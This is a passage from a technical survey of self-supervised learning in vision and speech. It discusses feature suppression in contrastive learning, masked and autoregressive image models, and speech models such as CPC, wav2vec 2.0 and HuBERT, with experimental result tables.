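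They then tested the same networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ordinary SimCLR network classified 28.86% of these by shape, and the lens raised this to over 40%. On a collection of 19 other vision tasks, the lens raised the average score from 48.79 to 51.51. Nearly all of the gain came from specialized images and from tasks about the structure of a scene, while the score on natural photographs fell slightly. ImageNet accuracy alone would not have revealed these gains. Minderer and colleagues concluded that SimCLR's alterations were highly adapted to ImageNet, and that shortcuts might still be limiting its performance elsewhere.

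### How a few bits can crowd out everything else

To measure feature suppression directly, researchers need to control how much information the competing features carry. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) introduces three datasets for this purpose.

In the first, they placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other of varying width. After training, they tested how well linear probes could identify a single digit of each size from the representation. The table shows the results for the small digit.

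| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Trained with labels (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.2 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 88.5 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 20.3 | 39.9 |

With a large neighbour and the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit that a linear probe could extract. Accuracy was close to the 16.5% scored by a network with random weights. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. Lowering the temperature delayed the collapse in accuracy on the small digit but did not prevent it. With digits of equal size, SimCLR learned just as well from eight on a canvas as from one, so crowding did not cause the collapse.

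The second dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs with a handwritten digit superimposed on each, repeated in nine fixed places so that crops would usually include it. Versions of the dataset differed in how many different digit images they used. With only four, each appears on a quarter of the photographs and supplies just 2 bits towards finding a partner. As the number of digit images grew, the network became better at recognizing digits and much worse at recognizing the objects in the photographs. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. The digits made little difference to a network trained with object labels.

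The third dataset comes closest to the thought experiment with the stamped number. The team added channels to each picture's red, green and blue ones and filled them with the bits of a random number. The alterations applied only to the colour channels, so both views had the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. The team found similar effects with ImageNet photographs, with several variants of the contrastive loss and with a method that stores extra negatives in memory. In a preliminary test, BYOL was also vulnerable to this easy cue, even though it uses no negatives.

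Chen, Luo and Li traced the effect to the uniformity part of the loss, which stops improving after a few bits. Preventing this would require the batch size to grow exponentially with the number of bits. A 30-bit cue would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain.

The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. A network that has to reproduce every pixel needs more than a cue that identifies the picture. The comparison covered only simple digit pictures, but it suggests that suppression depends on the loss and that an easy feature doesn't always cause it.

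These datasets are artificial, as the team acknowledged, but ordinary photographs contain a similar cue in their colour histograms. Contrastive learning works on ordinary photographs partly because researchers had already found this cue, the easiest one, and removed it.

### When a lower loss means worse features

As with jigsaws, a network can get better at the contrastive task while its features get worse. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues trained SimCLR at several temperatures and measured how often the network picked the right partner out of 4,096 candidates:

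| Temperature | Partner found (%) | ImageNet probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5 | 59.7 |
| 0.1 | 87.8 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

The network at 0.05 was the best of these at finding partners, but its features were worse than those of the networks at 0.1 and 0.5. When the team compared vectors without first scaling them to the same length, the network found the partner 92.1% of the time, but probe accuracy fell to 57.0%.

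Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even perfect training need not prevent an encoder from suppressing features. They define a feature as suppressed if changing its value does not change the distribution of representations. Under certain assumptions, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses any given feature or distinguishes all its values.

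For example, suppose pictures differ in colour and shape, which vary independently and evenly, and the alterations change neither. An encoder that represents only colour gives both views of a picture the same vector, so its alignment is perfect. Because the colours are evenly distributed, its vectors are too, so its uniformity is also perfect. An encoder that represents only shape does equally well. The loss is therefore the same for both, and something else, such as the architecture or the order in which the network learns features, must determine which one training produces.

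The proof assumes that there are infinitely many negatives and that each feature varies richly enough to fill the whole space of representations. Real features fit the second assumption less well, but the result does show that suppression isn't always a sign of insufficient training. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) also attributes suppression to the uniformity part of the loss, since a single evenly distributed feature can satisfy it.

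Robinson and colleagues then looked for the effect in trained networks. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten possibilities for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. The researchers also trained seven encoders on photographs of objects with handwritten digits superimposed. A lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. These results show that the loss is a poor guide for choosing between encoders. But they are correlations across different training settings, so they don't prove that lowering the loss made the encoders worse at shape, texture and objects.

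The difficulty of the negatives affected which features the networks learned. When the negatives were easy to tell from the partner, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Colour is easy in the sense that a linear probe can decode it fairly well even from an untrained network. Lowering the temperature or choosing negatives that the encoder represented similarly to x made the task harder. The encoders then represented shape and texture better, but colour worse.

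They explained this with a second proof. If a view, its partner and all the negatives share some feature, every encoder that reaches the lowest loss suppresses that feature. Encoding red, for example, doesn't help a network pick out one red picture among thousands of red pictures. Hard negatives are, by definition, pictures that agree with x on the features the encoder already uses. Concentrating on them forces the encoder to learn new features, but it also means that encoding the old ones no longer helps.

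Their remedy, implicit feature modification, is meant to avoid this trade-off. After the encoder has produced its vectors, an adversary moves the partner's vector away from x and the negatives' vectors towards x, each by a small distance ε. This weakens whichever features the encoder was using for that comparison. The calculation only requires subtracting ε from the partner's similarity and adding ε to each negative's. The network trains on the average of the ordinary loss and the modified one, which rewards keeping the old features while learning new ones.

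On the pictures with colour, shape and texture, the remedy improved how well the network represented all three features at each of three temperatures. The gains on more realistic data were small. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but several of the other gains were not statistically significant. Training on the modified loss alone did about as well as ordinary training, averaging 76.0% accuracy against 75.9% on four standard image collections.

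The formula suggests why the remedy has limits. Shifting the similarities by ε is equivalent to multiplying the weight of every negative by exp(2ε/τ). When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 at a temperature of 0.05. The network therefore needs a wider margin between the partner and the negatives, but a cue that already provides a wide margin can still satisfy the loss by itself.

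Other researchers have worked on the choice of negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) mentions a method that groups similar inputs into clusters and takes each input's negatives from its own cluster. The network then cannot use features shared by the whole cluster to tell an input from its negatives. By the second proof of Robinson and colleagues, this should also weaken the representation of those features if nothing else in the training preserves them.

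### Alterations as a choice of what to ignore

Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore the differences that alterations create between views of the same image. If one view of a flower is red and the other is blue, a network that encodes the colour precisely will give them different representations, and the loss penalizes this. Colour distortion therefore discourages the network from encoding colour at all, not just from using it as a shortcut. For many purposes the benefit outweighs the lost information, but colour helps to identify some flowers and birds.

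Chen, Kornblith and colleagues measured how much information is lost in this way. They added other alterations during training, such as rotation by quarter turns, and then trained small networks to tell from a view's representation which alteration it had undergone. They tested the representation both before and after the projection head:

| What the small network had to tell | Guessing (%) | Before the projection head (%) | After the projection head (%) |
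|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or reduced to edges | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |
| Colour or grey | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |

The information about rotation, which Gidaris and colleagues had built a pretext task on, was gone after the projection head. Small networks trained to predict rotation from the head's output did no better than chance. These networks had a hidden layer, so an inconvenient format is unlikely to explain their failure. Probe accuracy on ImageNet was also more than 10 points lower after the projection head than before it, and the team suspected that the loss of information was the reason.

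The loss applies only to the head's output, so the head can discard information that the loss penalizes while the encoder beneath it retains much of that information. This is why developers keep the layer before the head. Similarly, the rotation network's middle layers were better for recognizing objects than its last ones.

Whether the lost information matters depends on the downstream task, as with a watermark. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which is about diagnosing a type of leukaemia, reflects this by defining suppression relative to a chosen list of features. A representation suppresses features if it fails to capture at least one feature on the list.

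The alterations also affect which information survives. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) proves that contrastive learning can recover the factors behind the data, such as an object's position, size and type, with the distances between them intact. The proof covers an ideal case where the views vary in every factor and small changes are more common than large ones. If the alterations leave some factors fixed, an encoder that distorts the distances can reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them.

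SimCLR's alterations leave some factors fixed, since cropping or recolouring a wolf does not turn it into a fox. The loss therefore pushes the network to separate wolves from foxes, but does not directly push it to place wolves closer to foxes than to teapots. Zaliaduonis and colleagues argue that the architecture has to make up for this, because some networks can represent the true structure more easily than a distorted one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the choice of architecture mattered more when the alterations were less varied, which is consistent with this argument. They also proposed a corrected loss that encoders can minimise by preserving distances, although other encoders can minimise it too.

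*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) shows that a network needs to learn little about pictures to minimize the contrastive loss under some alterations. The alterations are crops that wrap around at the edges, changes in brightness and contrast, and an idealized blur that removes all detail finer than a certain size. One representation that minimizes the loss measures how strongly certain wave patterns, from coarse to fine, are present in the picture. A wrap-around crop shifts the picture, which does not change the strength of its waves. Brightness affects only the overall average, which the representation leaves out, and rescaling the vector cancels any change in contrast. The blur does not affect waves that are coarse enough. Two altered views of the same picture therefore get identical representations, while different pictures get different ones.

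A very simple network can compute this. The proof, which uses a close approximation to InfoNCE, applies to any large images whose statistics are the same in every region, including pure noise. Any selection of sufficiently coarse waves works equally well, so there is no reason to expect these features to help recognize objects. Torralba and Weiss concluded that useful features require harder alterations. For example, when they added noise to the crops, the simple network could no longer make the two views match exactly.

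It remains puzzling that contrastive learning teaches networks so much about objects. Torralba and Weiss point out that the alterations SimCLR makes to images have little to do with objects. Hand-designed features can often be made unaffected by all of these alterations, for instance by converting pictures to grey and evening out the contrast, but such features are not very good for recognition. Yet contrastively trained networks come close to those trained with labels, and earlier researchers even obtained useful features by contrastive training on computer-generated noise, which contains no objects.

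## What does predicting missing image content teach?

Masked prediction trains a network to fill in a hidden part of a photograph. It resembles language modelling more closely than predicting rotations or contrastive learning does, because the network has to produce content instead of choosing from a short list. A cue that only identifies the photograph is no longer enough. But the network has to predict every hidden pixel, including the many that have nothing to do with the objects in the picture.

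### Masked autoencoders

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), the best-known method of this kind. MAE cuts a photograph into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them at random. The encoder, a transformer that treats patches much as a language model treats tokens, processes the remaining 49. A smaller transformer, the decoder, takes the encoder's output and a placeholder for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and true pixels, computed only on the missing patches. After training, developers discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole photographs.

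Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks to fill in the hidden parts of photographs. As they hid more of each photograph, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% with about three quarters hidden. BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, typically has only 15% of its text hidden. The researchers attributed the difference to the redundancy of images. People can often fill in a missing patch by continuing the lines and textures around it, whereas a missing word usually requires some grasp of the sentence.

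The choice of which patches to hide also mattered. Keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid made the task easier and the reconstructions sharper, but probe accuracy fell to 66.0%. Removing 75% of the picture in large blocks made the task harder and the reconstructions blurrier, and accuracy fell to 63.9%. As with jigsaws, the network learned the most from a moderately difficult task, and better-looking reconstructions did not necessarily mean better features.

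The standard test makes MAE look rather weak. Contrastive encoders do better with a linear probe, but the ranking changes if researchers also continue training some of the encoder's own layers on labelled images, which they call fine-tuning. The encoder in this table has 24 blocks of layers:

| What the researchers trained on labels | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A linear layer on the frozen encoder | 73.5 |
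| Also half of the last block | 79.1 |
| Also the whole last block | 81.0 |
| The whole encoder | 84.9 |
| The whole encoder, without any pretraining | 82.5 |

Retraining a single block recovered most of the difference between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. This suggests that the encoder already held a lot of information about objects, but in a form that a weighted sum of activations could not extract. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored higher than MAE with a linear probe but lower when one or more blocks were tuned. Full fine-tuning can overstate the quality of features, because it can make up for poor ones. The same network reached 82.5% with no pretraining, so MAE added only 2.4 points. The gain was clearer in object detection, where a large encoder scored 53.3 after MAE training and 49.3 after training on ImageNet labels.

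The decoder does a similar job to SimCLR's projection head. Linear-probe accuracy was 65.5% with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with eight blocks. He et al. suggested that a deeper decoder takes over the work specific to reconstructing pixels, so the encoder's last layers can stay more abstract. After full fine-tuning, decoder depth made almost no difference to accuracy.

MAE needs few of the precautions that contrastive learning depends on. SimCLR relies on colour changes to stop the network from matching crops by their colour histograms, but adding colour changes to MAE lowered probe accuracy slightly, from 73.5% to 71.9%. A colour histogram is not enough to solve MAE's task, because it doesn't record where the parts of an object are in the image.

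### Why reconstruction can miss the class

An example shows why a network trained to reconstruct might encode the wrong things. Suppose each picture consists of two independent numbers. One is a nuisance, such as the brightness of the background, with mean 0 and variance 9. The other is the class, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with variance 1. A linear network has to compress each picture into one number and then reconstruct both original numbers from it.

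If the network keeps the nuisance, its best guess for the class signal is 0, so the mean squared error is 1 and the code explains 90% of the variance. If it keeps the class signal instead, the error is 9 and the code explains only 10%. A code that mixes the two, with weights cos θ and sin θ, explains (9cos²θ + sin²θ)/10, which is highest when the class signal has no weight. So the best code for reconstruction is useless for telling dogs from cats. This example fits a general result that Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) mention in the overview of *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, that the code of a linear autoencoder is closely related to the principal components of the data, the directions in which the data vary most.

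Real encoders are nonlinear and can store far more than one number. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the same conflict arises in photographs. They calculated the principal components of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, then trained classifiers on labeled pictures with some of the components removed. A classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top components, which explain 90% of the variation in the pixels, and 55% with only the bottom components, which explain 20%. Naming the object therefore doesn't require most of what a network needs to reproduce the photograph. The conflict was weaker for pictures without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, and stronger for detailed photographs and finer categories.

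A large enough encoder can keep both kinds of feature, but it learns them at very different speeds. Balestriero and LeCun found that their autoencoders learned the top components first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, so the reconstructions look good long before the features are useful. This slow learning may be why MAE's probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, whereas MoCo v3 stopped improving after about 300.

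The reconstruction loss is also a poor guide to whether an encoder has learned the useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, with one of each pair also trained on the labels. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. The useful features account for so little of the pixel variance that an encoder can learn or miss them without visibly changing the loss. Similarly, a contrastive encoder can reach the lowest loss while suppressing a feature.

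Some ways of corrupting the input can reduce the conflict. But for linear models, Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise equally in all directions never helps, whatever the downstream task. If a program adds noise of variance a to a feature of variance v, and the network has to restore the original, the best linear code recovers v²/(v + a) of that feature's variance. In the two-feature example, with a = 10, this is 4.26 for the nuisance and 0.09 for the class signal. The nuisance has the larger value for any a, as long as both features receive the same noise.

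Masking changes the ranking of features, and in the linear theory it helps on data such as CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification conflict. But the best mask size differed between datasets, and on a collection of handwritten Arabic digits any mask larger than one pixel did harm. Two MAE experiments are consistent with this theory, although their effects were small. When He and colleagues had the network predict only the largest principal components of each patch, probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. When they evened out the contrast within each patch, which gives faint detail more weight, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.9%.

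### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Another remedy is to predict representations of the hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which does this. I-JEPA selects four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of a photograph, and a large context block, from which it removes any overlap with the targets. A context encoder processes the rest of the context block. A target encoder processes the whole photograph, and I-JEPA keeps its vectors for the target patches. A small predictor network receives the context representation and the positions of the targets, and predicts those vectors. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vectors and the actual ones.

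The two encoders could reach zero loss by giving every patch the same vector. To prevent this, I-JEPA trains only the context encoder and the predictor. Like BYOL, it uses a slowly updated copy of the context encoder as the target encoder. The I-JEPA paper argues that the target encoder can leave out unpredictable pixel detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, whereas MAE's loss penalizes errors in that detail.

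Linear probes on ImageNet favoured I-JEPA at every size:

| Encoder | MAE (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.0 | 72.9 |
| Large | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Huge | 77.2 | 79.3 |

I-JEPA also trained for 300 to 600 passes through the data, compared with 1,600 for MAE. The fine-tuning results showed that linear probing puts MAE at a disadvantage, so the table mainly shows that I-JEPA's features are easier for a linear classifier to use.

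Methods that learn from altered views were still more accurate at fine distinctions. On a collection of plant and animal species, a linear probe reached 32.9% with MAE and 47.6% with I-JEPA, but 57.3% with iBOT, which combines altered views with masking. I-JEPA did better than such methods at counting objects and estimating depth. It is not trained to ignore anything in particular, and this would make it more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others.

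### More data does not repair a mismatched task

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when each approach should succeed. Joint embedding here means training a model to match its representations of two altered views of the same input, with some device to stop all the representations becoming identical. They studied linear models on data with a few important features and several irrelevant ones. They altered each input by adding noise, and could vary how closely this noise resembled the irrelevant features.

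They found exact formulas for the best encoder under each approach. Let v again be a feature's variance and a the variance of the noise that the alterations add to it. In the simple case where the features vary independently, the formulas amount to two ways of ranking features:

- reconstruction keeps the features with the largest v²/(v + a);
- joint embedding keeps the features with the largest v/(v + a), the share of the feature's variation that survives the alterations.

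Only the ranking for reconstruction depends on how large a feature is to begin with. In the dog-and-cat example, suppose the alterations also disturb the class signal a little, with noise of variance 0.25. The class signal then scores 0.8 under both rankings. For the one-number code to keep the class, the alterations must add enough noise to the nuisance to push its score below 0.8:

| Variance of the nuisance | Noise needed with joint embedding | Noise needed with reconstruction |
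|---|---|---|
| 9 | more than 2.25 | more than 92.25 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.125 | none |

When irrelevant variation is large, joint embedding depends far less on suitable alterations than reconstruction does. When it is small, reconstruction ignores it without any alterations, while joint embedding still needs suitable ones. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is small and nobody knows which alterations to use, and joint embedding otherwise. They expect irrelevant variation to be large in most real data.

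The amounts in the table assume unlimited data, so collecting more photographs does not lower them. If the alterations are smaller than that, both methods keep the nuisance no matter how many examples they are trained on. A supervised network, by contrast, is trained on many dogs against bright backgrounds and many against dark ones, all with the same label. With enough of these examples, a linear model's weight on brightness shrinks to zero. Without labels, extra photographs only make it more certain that brightness varies a lot.

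These theorems concern linear models with Gaussian noise. To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the photographs in a 100-category version of ImageNet, always corrupting a given photograph in the same way, and trained networks on the damaged collection. DINO and BYOL are joint-embedding methods, and MAE reconstructs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy under the mildest and the most severe corruption:

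| Method | Pixelation (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Zoom blur (%) | Average relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7 to 60.2 | 67.6 to 59.0 | 69.4 to 64.9 | 10.5 |
| BYOL | 66.7 to 58.7 | 67.2 to 56.4 | 70.1 to 63.8 | 12.4 |
| MAE | 64.9 to 46.8 | 61.6 to 44.8 | 64.1 to 51.3 | 25.1 |

MAE lost about twice as much as DINO and BYOL, as the theory predicts when irrelevant variation is strong. The comparison with DINO is the fairest because it used the same type of encoder as MAE, while BYOL used an older kind of network. All three trained for 500 passes over the data, which is short for MAE, and testing with fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

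They also showed that suitable alterations help. When they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, it reached 49.0% accuracy. Adding more fog as one of the alterations raised this to 67.1%, because the two views of a picture then differed in their fog and the network learned to ignore it. Networks trained with labels coped with fog much better even without this addition. The experiments with deep networks varied the corruptions and the alterations but not the number of photographs, so the evidence that more data cannot repair a mismatch comes from the theorems and from experiments with linear models.

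### Predicting the next patch

The nearest visual counterpart of a language model is an autoregressive image model, which predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it. OpenAI's *Image GPT* (2020) trained the architecture of the language model GPT-2 to predict photographs pixel by pixel, row by row. The photographs were at most 64 pixels wide, because larger ones took too much computation. A linear probe on the largest version, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a SimCLR network with 375 million parameters reached 76.5%. A smaller version took about 2,500 GPU-days to train, compared with about 70 for a contrastive network of similar quality.

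OpenAI also suggested that predicting the next piece might suit text better than images because text often contains examples of the tasks people later want done, such as questions followed by answers, whereas a row of pixels doesn't include the name of the object in the image.

El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues revived the idea in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) with AIM, which predicts whole patches instead of pixels. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images. As models grew or trained for longer, the loss fell and accuracy on later tasks rose, with no sign of levelling off. By contrast, in the jigsaw and SimCLR experiments where better pretext-task scores came with worse features, the researchers had changed the task.

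Next-patch prediction taught about as much as masked prediction when everything else was equal. In a small AIM model, it gave 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for masking three quarters of the patches and 70.3% for masking half. These figures come from an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch before a linear layer classifies the result. Patch order also mattered, with 77.4% for reading row by row and 75.7% for a fixed random order. The better orders kept the task about equally hard from the first patch to the last, which the AIM paper suggests forces the model to retain more information about the picture.

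AIM predicts a single set of pixel values for each patch, whereas a language model predicts probabilities, and its training minimizes squared error. When several continuations are plausible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average, which may not resemble any of them. Training this way still produced better features than training AIM as a language model. When El-Nouby and colleagues sorted the patches into a fixed vocabulary and had the model predict probabilities over it, accuracy fell to 75.9% or 74.5%, depending on the vocabulary.

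*An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, Radosavovic et al., 2025) follows language modeling more closely. Its model, Toto, uses the architecture of the language model LLaMA and predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 8,000 visual tokens. It was trained on about a trillion tokens, mostly from videos. Toto improved predictably with size, but more slowly than language models do.

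### Which layers hold the best features?

In all of these autoregressive models, the best features for recognizing objects came from well before the last layer. In Image GPT, feature quality rose steeply with depth and then declined a little. OpenAI proposed that the model first gathers information from the surrounding pixels and then uses it to predict the next one. In the largest AIM model, features from layer 20 of 32 reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.4% for the last layer. Toto's features were best about halfway through the network in all three model sizes.

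AIM's gap would probably have been larger without its prediction head, 12 extra blocks that the developers discard after training. Adding the head to a small model raised linear-probe accuracy from 64.0% to 70.0%. Rajasegaran and colleagues pointed out that MAE's best features are at the top of the encoder because a separate decoder does the reconstruction. A model without a separate decoder has to use its own last layers to make predictions, as the rotation network did to predict angles.

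### Where image models stand now

The following ImageNet results come from attentive probes, using the best layer where the researchers reported one:

| Model | What it learned to predict | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | Next visual token | 1.1 | 75.3 |
| MAE | Masked pixels | 0.6 | 80.9 |
| AIM | Next patch | 1.2 | 82.3 |
| AIM | Next patch | 6.5 | 84.0 |
| DINOv2 | Representations of other views | 1.0 | 86.4 |

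DINOv2, a joint-embedding model, did better than an AIM model more than six times its size. The two models were trained on different data, and El-Nouby and colleagues attributed 1 to 1.5 points of the gap to DINOv2's higher-resolution input images, which doesn't account for all of it. They acknowledged that joint embedding gives stronger features for a given model size, but argued that it takes many tricks to train, while AIM improves as it grows without them.

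These comparisons don't include the newest joint-embedding models, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 (both 2025), so they cannot show whether autoregressive models have caught up or fallen further behind. Like I-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 predicts the representations of hidden regions, but in video instead of still images.

Newer autoregressive models have different prediction targets. AIM's successor, described in *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024), was trained on up to 6.4 billion images paired with text, so its features no longer show what can be learned from images alone. *Separators in Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining for Vision Mamba* (2026) groups neighbouring patches into clusters and predicts one cluster at a time, which preserves more of the image's layout than predicting patches one by one. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) trained a model on 2.4 million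 hours of video, with a predictor and decoder separate from the encoder, much as MAE separates its encoder and decoder.

*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) combines the two lines of work. It further trains a language model on video to predict the representation of the next patch, instead of its pixels or a token from a fixed vocabulary. The model predicts patches in sequence, as in language modelling, and its target resembles V-JEPA 2's.

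## What decides which information speech models keep?

A speech recording contains words, but also the speaker's identity, style and emotion, background noise, and distortions from the channel, such as a telephone line (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*). A transcription program should keep the words and ignore the voice, while a program that identifies speakers should do the reverse. Speech is a useful test of what a pretext task teaches because researchers can measure separately how well a network represents words, speakers and phones (individual sounds such as the "b" in "bat").

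Speech has no ready-made vocabulary to predict. A waveform consists of thousands of measurements per second, and nothing in it reliably marks where one sound ends and the next begins. Researchers therefore have to choose what the network should predict.

### Contrastive predictive coding

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network to predict what comes next in a recording. An encoder turns the waveform into one vector for every 10 milliseconds. A second network processes these vectors in order and summarizes everything so far in a context vector. The model uses the context vector to predict the encoder's vector for each of the next 12 steps, or 120 milliseconds. The InfoNCE loss, which this paper introduced, trains the model to pick the true future vector out of a set of candidates, so the model doesn't have to reproduce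 the sound.

Neighbouring slices of speech are so alike that a network learns little by predicting only the near future. When the network predicted just two steps ahead, a linear probe on its context vectors identified 28.5% of phones, barely more than the 27.6% for an untrained network. The probe identified 57.6% when the network predicted four steps ahead, 64.6% at twelve steps and 63.8% at sixteen. A network of the same design trained on phone labels reached 74.6%.

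The choice of negatives matters because the speaker will almost certainly be the same a tenth of a second from now. If the negatives come from other people's recordings, the network can reject them by voice without learning to predict which sound comes next. It could use a background hum or a muffled microphone to tell the recordings apart just as well.

A rough calculation shows how much recognizing the voice could help. Each chip processed eight 1.28-second extracts at a time, and each extract produced 128 vectors. If all 1,024 vectors served as candidates, picking the right one would take 10 bits. Recognizing the voice would usually narrow the choice to the 128 vectors from one extract, which supplies 3 bits, and the other 7 would have to come from the speech itself. But if no negatives came from the current extract, the voice alone would nearly always be enough.

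Van den Oord and colleagues trained networks with different negatives and measured how well a linear probe could identify phones:

| Source of the negatives | Current recording included (%) | Current recording excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Various speakers | 64.6 | 57.3 |
| The same speaker | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| The current recording only | 65.2 | – |

Excluding the current recording from the negatives lowered accuracy by 7.3 points when the negatives came from various speakers, but by only 0.9 points when they came from the same speaker. This is what we would expect if the network uses the voice as a shortcut. The four settings without the large drop are within a point of each other, so a few negatives that share the speaker's voice seem to be enough to make the network learn phones.

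The network also learned a lot about voices. With the standard mix of speakers, a linear probe on a single context vector identified the correct speaker out of 251 in 97.4% of cases. A network trained to identify speakers reached 98.5%, while a probe on standard spectral features reached only 17.6%.

A network can keep speaker information even when the voice does not help it reject negatives. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined contrastive predictive networks trained only with negatives from the same speaker. In the larger network, a linear probe choosing among 40 speakers was wrong for only 0.45% of the vectors. Liu and colleagues did not determine why. The voice may be useful for prediction even when every candidate shares it, because it affects how each upcoming sound will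 come out. Whatever the reason, finding the speaker in a representation does not show that the network used the voice as a shortcut.

### wav2vec 2.0

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined contrastive learning with masking. Its encoder produces a vector every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these vectors, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds, and a transformer uses the speech on both sides to fill the gaps. For each hidden step, the model has to distinguish the true content from 100 distractors from other hidden steps in the same recording, so all the candidates share the same voice.

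The model also simplifies the candidates through a step called quantization, which discards fine detail. It replaces each candidate with a pair of entries, one from each of two learned lists of 320, so there are at most 102,400 different candidates. When Baevski and colleagues left this step out, the network found the right candidate 78% of the time instead of 62%, but after fine-tuning on transcribed speech its word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) rose from 7.97% to 8.58%. They explained that unquantized candidates contain details of the speaker and background that make the task easier. Since the distractors come from the same recording, the details that helped were presumably ones that change during it, such as a passing noise or the pitch of the voice.

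Quantizing the transformer's input as well as the targets gave a much higher error rate, 12.18%. So fine detail helped the model as input but hurt it as a prediction target.

A large version pretrained on 53,000 hours of audiobooks needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clear recordings. That result used a separate language model to favour likely sequences of words. Without the language model, the error rate was 40.2%.

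### HuBERT and its pseudo-labels

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) kept almost the same architecture in *HuBERT* but fixed the targets in advance. They computed a standard summary of the spectrum for each short slice of sound and used these summaries to group similar slices into 100 clusters. The cluster numbers served as pseudo-labels, which are categories that a program assigns without human help. They then hid stretches of each recording and trained the network to predict the cluster number of every hidden slice.

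In the second round, they clustered the trained network's sixth-layer activations, this time into 500 groups, and trained a new network from scratch to predict the new labels. This procedure is called iterative refinement. Knowing a slice's spectral cluster removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty about its phone, while knowing its sixth-layer cluster removes nearly two thirds.

Hsu and colleagues compared different labels, and also compared applying the loss to hidden slices, visible slices or both. The last three columns give word error rates on difficult recordings, after fine-tuning:

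| Source of the labels | Uncertainty about the phone removed (%) | Loss on hidden slices (%) | Loss on both (%) | Loss on visible slices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, 100 clusters | 24 | 17.86 | 29.57 | 96.37 |
| First-round network, 500 clusters | 64 | 11.91 | 13.47 | 23.29 |
| Second-round network, 500 clusters | 70 | 10.75 | 11.59 | 13.79 |
| A system trained on transcripts | 81 | 10.38 | 9.16 | 9.79 |

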